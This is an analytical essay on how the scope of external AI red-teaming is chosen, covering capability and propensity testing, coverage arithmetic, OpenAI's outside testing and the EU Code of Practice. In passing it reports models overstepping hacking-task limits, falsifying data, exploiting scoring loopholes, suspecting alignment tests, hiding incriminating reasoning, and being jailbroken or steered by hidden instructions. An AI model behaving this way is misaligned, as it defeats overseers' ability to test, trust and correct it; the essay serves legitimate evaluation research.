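# How the scope of external AI red-teaming is set: capability lists, coverage and real-world harm

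## How a list sets the scope of outside testing

Red-teaming means testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. A tester may ask a chatbot for help with a crime, slip a misleading instruction into a document the system will read, or put an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) into a mock company network and see what damage it does. Developers' own staff do a lot of this testing. In external red-teaming, the testers come from outside the developer and may be invited specialists, paid firms, independent researchers or government institutes.

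Before outside testers start, someone decides what they will look for, usually by choosing a taxonomy, a list of capabilities or risks sorted into categories. The categories that a law, a standard, a contract or a company's own policy obliges testers to test form a required list. A test's scope also includes the version of the model, the system around it (its tools, filters and data), the access testers get and the time they have, so two teams can work from the same list and run very different tests.

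### From war games to AI models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia's forces and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation used the same colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, with red for the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Defense Department set up formal red-team units, and the army trained officers to challenge the assumptions behind a plan. In computer security, the National Security Agency was already using red teams to probe classified systems in the 1980s, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to attack their own systems.

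Majumdar and colleagues criticize AI companies for adopting only the narrow half of this tradition. A military red team could ask whether a plan was a good idea at all. An AI red team mostly gets an existing model and looks for flaws in it, so nobody asks the team whether the system suits the job or what happens once people rely on it.

Official definitions have not narrowed the scope much. The 2023 US executive order on AI defined red-teaming broadly, as structured testing meant to uncover an AI system's "flaws and vulnerabilities". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) pointed out that this leaves open which flaws to look for, who should look for them, with what resources, and what anyone should do with the findings.

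A benchmark is a fixed set of scored questions or tasks, so if a model refuses one, the scorer records the refusal and the test moves on. A red-teamer can instead try again another way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names this ability to adapt to the particular system as the main advantage of red-teaming. The drawback is that results are harder to reproduce and compare. In practice, the two methods overlap. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and found that some only run a stored set of attack prompts, which is in effect a benchmark made of attacks. Open-ended testing is at the opposite extreme, since testers may pursue problems that are on no list.

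External testers also vary in how much they control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates authority over design (who picks the targets, defines harm and chooses the metrics) from authority over infrastructure (who controls the computing power, funding and access to the model). An outsider can have some of one and none of the other. In a 2025 joint exercise between governments, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no documented case of Kenya running a model.

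With commercial models, the developer usually holds both kinds of authority. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that the leading companies largely control what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays and what the public sees. Some developers have recently let outside evaluators work from inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six of its evaluators spending four months within OpenAI. These evaluators still count as external because the developer does not employ them. They see far more than someone limited to a chat window, but the company still helps set the terms.

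### Four kinds of entry

Lists of this sort tend to mix entries that need quite different tests. An entry may name a capability, a propensity, a harm such as stolen savings, or a method of attack, which is a way of getting the system to misbehave. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it "tends to do". *X-AgentRed* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle personal services, labels harmful outcomes separately from the factors that cause them.

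Suppose a list contains the entry "help with a cyberattack".

If the tester reads the item as a capability, she checks whether the model can find and exploit a flaw in a protected network. She wants the model's best performance, so she gives it good tools, a generous budget and many tries. She also asks for a version without the usual refusals, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model has the skill. One clear success may be enough to show that it does.

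If the entry refers to a tendency, the tester has to find out whether the model breaks into systems when nobody told it to. She gives it ordinary jobs, such as repairing a server, leaves a tempting shortcut through someone else's system, and counts how often the model takes it. She needs the version customers will get, and she needs many runs because she is measuring a rate. The model may also notice the test and behave better than usual. Methods for testing tendencies are less mature than those for testing capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) observes that evaluators have mostly measured capabilities and have lacked a proper formal model for propensities.

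If the entry means a harm, the tester starts from a victim, such as a hospital that loses its patient records, and works backwards to ask who would attack it and what the model would add to what those attackers can already do. Even brilliant hacking would count for little if the hospital's defences stopped it.

If the entry refers to a method of attack, the tester keeps the goal fixed and varies the way of reaching it. She might check whether instructions hidden in an email can make an office assistant hand over company data. This time the safeguards must be on, because she is testing them. CSET uses nearly the same example to show that a tool built to test hidden instructions will not fully capture the risk that the assistant destroys digital infrastructure on its own while working for a well-meaning user.

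A model can do well on one reading of "cyberattacks" and badly on another, so readers learn little from "tested for cyberattacks" unless they know which reading the testers used. Lists that mix methods, capabilities and harms also make counts unreliable. If a hidden instruction tricks an agent into stealing data, that one scenario could be counted three times, as a method, a capability and a harm.

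### From list to test plan

The first step is to choose and define the categories. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government institutes, covers automatically scored tests and not red-teaming, but its opening steps apply to both: decide why to run the test, define precisely what it measures, and state what it excludes. Red-teamers then turn a category into a threat model, which describes the system, its weak points, the people involved and the circumstances in which harm could occur. CSET compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the team lockpicks, and the team will learn little about the staff. If it fears smooth talkers, it gives the team personnel files instead.

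Organisers also have to set priorities, since no team has time to test everything. Feffer and colleagues suggest that they write down why they put one weakness ahead of others and how much risk they would accept. Sensible grounds for ranking would be how severe the harm is and whether it can be reversed. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), current practice instead tends to favour risks that are easy to measure, fit regulatory compliance or have caused public controversy.

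The organisers then recruit testers, and their choice of people further changes what gets tested. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowds with limited time tended to test areas that were easy to attack, which could leave harder areas untested. Subject specialists had more time and freedom and went into more detail, but on different risks.

The plan must also specify which version of the model testers get and what kind of access they have. They may get a chat window, a programming interface, a version without safeguards, or a look at the model's internal workings. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outsiders typically get limited access, limited technical information and little time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently,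 outsiders often saw only the final version, shortly before public release. That is too late to catch harm that a model does inside the company during development.

There is now good evidence that the way testers' tasks are written affects how often attacks succeed. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them to name three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An AI attacker followed each of the resulting 45 sets of instructions against five models, making 22,500 attacks in all. The kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as switching to a different target model, which shifted them by about 1.31.

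More detailed instructions did not reliably make attacks more successful. Against one well-guarded model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions said only "physical harm" and about 5% when they named something more specific, apparently because the specific wording set off refusals. The attackers were AI models, so human testers might respond differently, though their instructions probably affect them too.

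Someone then has to score the results and decide, for example, whether one success in a hundred tries counts as a failure of the model, or whether a vague answer counts as help. Over half of the evaluation tools that CSET examined used an AI model as the judge, with no assurance in their documentation that the judge was reliable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

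The last step is the report. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should hold only for the stated version, uses and conditions, and that the report should list what the evaluators left out. A finding reported this way can support a safety claim, which is a specific, testable assertion about a model's safety, with its conditions and limits stated. "Ten specialists, working for two weeks on this version with its filters on, did not get a working attack" is a safety claim, but "The model is safe from misuse" is not specific enough to be one. A safety case is a structured argument, built from safety claims, that the risks of an activity are adequately managed.

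However, readers may not see the evidence for a claim. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the existence of redactions, so readers at least know that something is missing.

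### Breadth, depth and completeness

People often summarize a finished test with a coverage figure. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red-teaming, uses "coverage" to mean a comprehensive view of a system's entire "harm surface". This usage conflates how much of the list the testers got through with how good the list was.

Coverage, in the stricter sense, is the share of a taxonomy's categories that testers have tested, reported together with how thoroughly they tested each one. The share is its breadth:

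breadth = categories tested ÷ categories on the list

The thoroughness is its depth. Depth has no single formula. The number of attempts is part of it, and so are the hours spent, the skill of the testers, the variety of their approaches and the access they had. Completeness is a separate quantity:

completeness = harm that falls inside the list ÷ all the harm that matters

Suppose a list has ten categories, and testers make 200 attempts in each of seven, five in each of two, and none in the last. The developer truthfully announces that the exercise covered 90% of the list. Suppose also that the system causes 100 equally serious harms in its first year, six in each listed category and 40 of a kind that nobody had listed.

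| Where the harm fell | Attempts before release | Part of the "90%"? | Harms in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven categories | 200 each | Yes | 42 |
| Two categories | 5 each | Yes | 12 |
| One category | None | No | 6 |
| Outside the list | None | Does not enter the sum | 40 |

The two categories with only five attempts each count as much toward the 90% as two thoroughly tested ones. Five attempts establish very little, because a model that fails one attempt in ten would pass all five 59% of the time. If the developer counted only categories with at least 100 attempts, breadth would fall to 70%.

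Completeness here is 60%, but only 42 of the 100 harms fell in categories that anyone had tested properly. The 40 unlisted harms do not affect the completeness figure. More attempts in the nine tested categories would add depth without raising completeness. The developer could reach 100% without running another test by merging the untested categories into tested ones.

In practice, nobody can fill in the last column before release, and they can fill in only part of it afterwards. Breadth can be measured by counting, but measuring completeness requires an estimate of harm that includes kinds no one has thought of yet. This is presumably why reports so seldom give such an estimate. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when the red team had limited access or resources.

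### Judging by outcomes

Outcome-based evaluation judges a system, or the testing of that system, by observed behaviour in use, incidents and measured harm, rather than starting from a list of capabilities.

Usage data are records of what people ask a system to do and how it responds. They can reveal a use that no tester imagined, or show that a weakness that looked alarming in a test rarely comes up in actual use. The developer holds most of these records, so outsiders also depend on the developer for this information.

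Incident reports describe events in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. They don't require a category defined in advance, but someone has to notice the event, connect it to the AI system and report it. A dramatic breach is more likely to be reported than slightly bad advice given to a million people.

Researchers can run controlled trials with people before any real harm occurs. In a human uplift study, they compare how well people carry out a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for one, with and without an AI system. For the cyberattack entry, they might randomly assign novices to attack a practice network using either the model or an ordinary search engine, then compare how far each group gets. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) treats such studies as a form of field-testing and compares them to drug trials, which take place in increasingly realistic conditions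 before a drug reaches the market. *Reality Check* (2025) suggests pairing field tests with red-teaming to learn whether a weakness that attackers found also appears in regular use. Someone still has to choose the task and the measure of success before a trial, so a trial also depends on a short list.

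## OpenAI's expert red-teaming, where the developer chooses the list

OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. The company invites the testers, decides which version of a model they see and usually chooses the subjects they work on.

### The GPT-4 exercise

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before it released the model. There were 41 of them, according to *What is Red Teaming?*, a collection of case studies from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI. Most worked in fairness, alignment research (how to make AI systems do what people intend), trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education or healthcare.

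OpenAI mostly chose fields where earlier AI systems had shown risks or where people were increasingly interested in using language models. It then looked for people with research or work experience in those fields. These criteria are sensible, but they favour risks that were already apparent. A harm that earlier systems hadn't shown, in a field with little interest in using language models, could only be covered if one of the experts happened to find it.

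OpenAI started with a guess about which areas were riskiest, then tested them and adjusted over several rounds as it added safeguards. The Forum's account calls the exercise "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards, in which OpenAI admitted that its safeguards were still brittle.

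Microsoft, which was building GPT-4 into its Bing search engine, explored the raw model before listing the risks to test. More than 20 of its own specialists looked for as many kinds of failure as they could, and the list came from what they found. More than 50 specialists then tested the Bing chatbot against the list in weekly rounds. They still found new risks, and Microsoft changed its priorities to deal with them. The testers were mostly employees, so this was not external red-teaming, but it suggests that even a list drawn from open-ended testing of the same model can be incomplete.

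### Planning a campaign

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as it stood several models later. OpenAI's staff make the initial choice of areas to test, because they have seen the early test results and know what the new model should be able to do. They consider where they expect it to be more capable, where earlier models ran into trouble with content policy, and how people are likely to use it. Ideally, they also attach a question to each area: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The outside testers can then narrow or widen the areas.

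A sample list in the paper has sixteen areas, including natural sciences, cybersecurity, privacy, law, elections, and violence and self-harm. What testers look for varies by area. For natural sciences, they assess a capability, including how much it changes the speed or cost of a dangerous project or the expertise required. For violence and self-harm, they check whether the model refuses. For persuasiveness, they check, among other things, whether the model has become more willing to form emotional attachments.

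OpenAI's priorities change with the product. For GPT-4, it prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous and power-seeking behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it put more weight on misleading pictures and on bias in how the system portrays people. OpenAI also varies its choice of testers, considering their age, gender, location and languages as well as their profession.

OpenAI faces an unresolved trade-off in choosing which model version to give testers. A version without safeguards lets them assess raw capability early, but it is harder to use and may not show everything the finished model can do. Once OpenAI adds some safeguards, testers can check refusals, but not the protection that customers will get. Even a nearly finished version may lack the monitoring and enforcement that OpenAI runs on its live products. Testers can examine the full set of protections only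 after release, when the public is already using the product.

OpenAI also decides how much freedom testers have in each campaign. They often get open-ended instructions in exploratory campaigns, while in structured ones OpenAI specifies the areas to test, the threat models and the reporting format.

### From a finding to an automated test

Testers usually record a problem as a prompt and the model's answer, with a category, a severity rating and notes. OpenAI's staff then work out whether an existing policy covers the behaviour. If none does, they decide whether to write one or to change how they want the model to behave.

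The developer can then build an automated test from the testers' prompts. With DALL-E 3, exploratory testing exposed gaps around misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers'. It then used another GPT-4 system to check whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 refused or rewrote prompts that broke the rules.

The testing of GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, is a better argument for letting testers look beyond a list. Red-teamers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered, which few people would probably have thought to list. OpenAI then built a routine test to detect when the model departs from its approved voice.

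Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that human red-teaming is slow and expensive, and reusing its results in automated tests makes sense. However, a test of this sort checks for a problem that someone has already found. OpenAI can use it to detect whether voice imitation has returned, but people still have to find new problems.

### Outside testing since GPT-5

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides the company's external assessments into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject-matter experts.

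In an independent evaluation, an outside organisation uses its own methods to assess a particular capability. For GPT-5, the subjects were long autonomous tasks, scheming (covertly pursuing aims of its own), deception and evading oversight, planning laboratory work, and offensive hacking. OpenAI describes this as "open-ended testing", but the subject is fixed before the testers start, so they choose only their methods.

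When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, it asked outside assessors to review how it tested the danger the model could pose if someone retrained it to do harm. OpenAI ran the experiment itself because few organisations outside the big AI companies have the equipment to do so. The assessors spent several weeks checking the procedure and results. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

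For expert probing, OpenAI gave specialists a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful. The specialists invented their own biological scenarios and scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

OpenAI distinguishes all this from red-teaming, which it now describes as stress-testing particular safeguards. A year earlier, Ahmad and colleagues put discovering new risks first among red-teaming's purposes. OpenAI may well still look for new risks this way, but that work has no obvious place in the new scheme.

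Each outside organisation tends to get similar subjects to test from one model to the next. METR has mostly measured how long a task OpenAI's models can complete on their own, while SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, supplied a virology test for GPT-5. Apollo Research has looked for deception, testing whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform and, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, how often GPT-6 Astra falsified data. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability and its safeguards. It also checked whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within the limits of a hacking task. In a minority of cases the model went beyond them, even when the instructions made them explicit.

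Since GPT-5, METR and Apollo have been able to read the models' written reasoning, which can reveal deception that the final answer hides. This access may be becoming less useful. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI reported that the model was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it.

Outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, never makes payment depend on the result, and reviews and approves what they publish. In its report on GPT-5, METR warned readers that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, and that this was not true of any other report on its website. OpenAI set out further terms for assessors in September and November 2026.

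### The 2026 playbook

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) is mainly about how far a result supports the claim that people draw from it. An evaluator may want to find a model's best possible performance, check whether its safeguards hold, or compare two systems. These goals need different "harnesses", meaning the tools, memory and instructions around the model. A comparison needs the same harness for both systems, while a test of maximum ability needs whichever harness helps the model most.

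Scores also depend on how many tokens (the small chunks of text a model processes) the model is allowed to use. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit in one hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI advises describing such a score as a lower bound.

The playbook also tells evaluators to check whether the model really did what the score suggests. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting loopholes in the tasks or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

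In a test of GPT-5.5, Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might stop its release or cause people to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly. But its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of the samples, and in none of the samples from a comparison condition. It might behave differently if it did not suspect a test.

This is good advice and should make tests deeper. It doesn't make them more complete, because OpenAI gives no guidance on which subjects outsiders should examine. OpenAI also doesn't explain how outsiders should test propensities.

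External testers can devise an attack while the developer provides the requests used to test it. The UK institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. They tested it on harmful requests that OpenAI had supplied.

### How company thresholds feed the list

Many of these subjects come from OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A safety framework is a company's policy for managing catastrophic risks. It usually names a few kinds of dangerous capability and sets thresholds at which the company must take further precautions.

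When a threshold has been set, testers can check whether the model has reached it. OpenAI wanted to know whether retraining could bring gpt-oss up to the "High" level in biology or hacking. It also used the biology experts' scores for GPT-5 to help judge how much the model would help a novice.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that met the higher, "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI ran internal and third-party expert evaluations to measure the extent of this ability. On ExploitBench, which tests turning known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% without its production safeguards, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, a harder test of the same skill, it scored 42.4% against 30.3%. ExploitBench cannot measure ability beyond a perfect score, so crossing a threshold also creates a need for more tests of the same kind.

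The framework therefore directs expert time and special access towards the capabilities OpenAI already tracks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, credit OpenAI with publishing its criteria for tracking a risk. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI does not explain why the categories it left out fail these criteria. The criteria suit a biological weapon much better than a harm that builds up over many conversations, such as ChatGPT's flattery of users after an April 2025 update.

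### Frameworks and unknown risks

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion concerns open-ended red-teaming by third parties. For full marks, a company must commit to having outsiders look for unknown risks before release, whether new kinds of danger or new routes to a familiar one. It must also state what time, resources, access and expertise the outsiders will have, and justify why these are enough.

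| Company | Overall score | Covers risks known from the literature | Staff look for unknown risks | Outsiders look for unknown risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
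| xAI | 16% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Amazon barely acknowledges the idea and scores 10%, the lowest mark above zero. OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover known risks best, but neither commits to looking for unknown ones before release.

These scores rate published commitments, not practice, so OpenAI gets 0% even though exploratory red-teaming has found problems that it went on to fix. Stelling and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that a research paper may describe something a company did once, while a framework is an ongoing commitment. The 0% means that OpenAI could stop exploratory testing by outsiders without breaking its framework. Some of the scores are also out of date, because in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy they were based on.

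### Working from a list

Some evidence on how lists affect testers' daily work comes from China. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people who did red-teaming or closely related work. Only two worked for third-party red-teaming companies. Most of the others were company staff or university researchers, and more than half had under a year's experience. A sample like this can show that something happens, but not how often, and the study did not look at OpenAI in particular.

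Industry testers seldom decided alone what to test and often negotiated their plans with developers and clients, particularly when they worked for a third party. One outsourced tester's team found a serious design flaw in a weather-prediction system. The leadership was furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks because it wanted the defenders to win.

The defenders often saw the list of risks in advance and strengthened the system against those patterns, so testers came under pressure to produce something new. A manager told one expert to "use your imaginations", since the engineers would already have fixed any successful attack documented online. Ren and colleagues conclude that taxonomies can turn from flexible guides into "rigid scripts". At one social media company, four team members split a fixed list of keywords to monitor, and their discussions did not go beyond it.

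A developer should fix known weaknesses before a test. But a team that has studied the list can block the listed examples and leave the underlying weakness in place, and a tester told to skip familiar attacks won't find out. Ren and colleagues would keep taxonomies, and suggest that testers could use them to compare and combine attacks and so find blind spots. That seems to me the right remedy, but it is hard to carry out when the client controls the plan.

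### Who should choose the questions?

Developers have a reasonable case for choosing what experts test. They know the model best before release and can see where its abilities have improved sharply. Some of the work involves dangerous information or models without safeguards, so developers need to control access. Experts' time is also scarce, so it makes sense to focus on the most likely dangers. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) treats outside assessment as a complement to a process that internal teams run. Outsiders can confirm the developer's claims, contribute independent methods and supply missing expertise.

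A developer that chooses the list decides what it is tested on. It can steer outside testers towards subjects on which it expects to do well, or unintentionally pass on its blind spots to them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

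Financial ties between evaluators and developers make this worse. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and classed 68% of them as internal. The same few outside evaluators recurred, and some received funding from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by a member of the campaign group ControlAI, goes further and argues that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies and that their work shifts the burden of proof away from the companies.

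That last argument seems too strong. METR halved its own estimate for GPT-5.4 after checking it, and outsiders have published unflattering results about OpenAI's models. But the developers' reasons justify less control than they have. Secrecy about biological weapons is no reason to stop outsiders from choosing to study flattery or bias. Outsiders could keep part of their time for subjects they choose, so that the developer doesn't set the priorities alone.

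### What companies did with the findings

Outside testing can reduce harm only if someone acts on the results, as OpenAI has in some cases. Before OpenAI released one DALL-E system, for example, red-teamers found a type of wording that got around the system's filter for sexual content, and OpenAI strengthened the filter.

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examined whether AI companies responded publicly to findings from outside evaluations. It collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer, and 179 met the analysts' criteria for significant risk. The analysts found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of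 the 179 (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company publicly linked it to the finding. The 86% may therefore include problems that companies fixed without saying so. Outsiders often cannot distinguish these from problems that companies ignored, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many system cards mention outside evaluators but give little detail about their methods.

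The count also depends on the companies' own lists, because the analysts treated a finding as adverse only if it pointed to a possible hazard under developers' published safety frameworks. They would have excluded any finding about a harm that no framework covers before checking whether a company had responded to it.

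## The EU Code of Practice, where a regulator's code names the risks

OpenAI picks the subjects for its own testing campaigns and can change them at any time. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess the risks those models pose. A code of practice written by experts for the EU names four risks that every signatory must assess.

### The Act and the Code

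The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they affect public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that use the model.

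Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. It does not list the risks to test for.

The list is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, July 2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. Following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, but signatories know roughly what the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, will check. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

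The AI Office picked the chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the Code. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it chose them for their expertise, experience and independence, including a lack of financial interests. Two researchers, Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, and a former member of the European Parliament, Marietje Schaake, chaired the groups behind the safety chapter. Developers did not write the list of risks, but they had a say in it, along with the hundreds of people from industry, academia and civil society who took part in the process.

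The list of named risks got shorter during drafting. The first draft, in November 2024, also named large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, only four risks were mandatory, and discrimination had moved to a list of others that developers could consider. The final text keeps the same four mandatory risks but also requires signatories to review a wider range of risks and decide which apply. It still lists automated AI research as a possible source of risk.

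### Types and sources of risk

Appendix 1 of the Code begins with five broad types of risk, to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, which match the Act's definition. Its examples include major accidents, failures of critical infrastructure, and harm to public mental health, privacy, non-discrimination, the environment and democratic processes.

The appendix then describes the characteristics of a systemic risk. The essential ones come from the Act. Six others strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic, such as how quickly the harm could happen, whether it could set off further harms, and how hard it would be to reverse.

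The Code then lists possible sources of systemic risk, separating capabilities from propensities. The 14 capabilities include hacking, manipulating people, planning over long periods and evading human oversight. The ten propensities include discriminatory bias, making things up, resisting changes to the model's goals and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties that a person in the same position would have. Another 13 entries concern the model's setting, such as its access to tools, its number of users and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

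These 37 entries are prompts for thinking about what could go wrong, not tests or categories that a developer must test. They leave some room for new technology. AI agents, for example, have no category of their own, but in its answers to common questions about the Act, the European Commission connects them to the entries on autonomous operation, long-term planning, tools, human oversight and interaction with other AI systems. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary.

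### The four mandatory risks

The appendix ends with four "specified" risks, which every signatory must assess whatever else it finds.

The chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear category covers attacks and accidents that a model could make possible. A model might make weapons of these kinds much easier for a malicious person to obtain, or much more damaging. The cyber offence category covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks. In both categories, the concern is how much a model would add to what attackers can already do. Human uplift studies, one of the methods the Code suggests, can measure this.

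Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and power-seeking, so testers have to measure tendencies as well as abilities.

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. A chatbot that harms individual users without any strategy fits this definition poorly.

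The list overlaps a lot with what companies already test. OpenAI's outside testers were working on biology, hacking and deception before the EU could enforce anything. Outside evaluations of OpenAI's recent models cover manipulation much less, so the mandatory list probably adds most there.

### Looking for further risks

A signatory must look beyond the four named risks and list the risks its model could pose, starting from the five broad types. It must take account of general research, evidence about this model and similar ones (including serious incidents and near misses), and relevant information from the AI Office or its Scientific Panel. The Commission appointed this panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). For the general research, the Code suggests searching incident databases, interviewing experts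 and consulting members of the public, including vulnerable groups.

The developer then examines the nature and sources of each risk on its list and decides which are systemic. For each of these, and for the four mandatory risks, it writes scenarios of how the harm could occur. It must also evaluate the model and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be.

The evaluations must include open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviour. This is progress, because Stelling and colleagues found that companies' own safety frameworks mostly lack such a commitment. But the Code calls for evaluations of each risk the developer has already identified, so open-ended testing means looking for surprises within a known risk, such as hacking or manipulation. A tester who discovered an entirely new danger would presumably report it, and the developer would then have to consider it. The developer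 has no duty, however, to let outsiders search for unlisted dangers before release.

### Outside evaluators and the two exemptions

Signatories must test the model themselves and have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it for each systemic risk. An independent evaluator is not financially, operationally or managerially dependent on the company. Evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience testing models and proper information security, and must agree to protect confidential information.

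A company doesn't need outside evaluators for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To use this exemption, it must meet three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- It knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

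The comparison works risk by risk, so a company might need outsiders for hacking and not for biological weapons.

This saves evaluators from repeating work on a small update, which makes sense when there are so few of them. But the rules for choosing the reference model are too loose. It can be a model that went through the whole process, or any model that was on the market before the Code came out, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A company could therefore skip outside evaluation of a newer model by comparing it with an older one that never had an outside evaluation. The benchmarks can also be lightweight, and a benchmark of ability will not show that a model has become more deceptive. The company has to account for such a change only if it knows about it.

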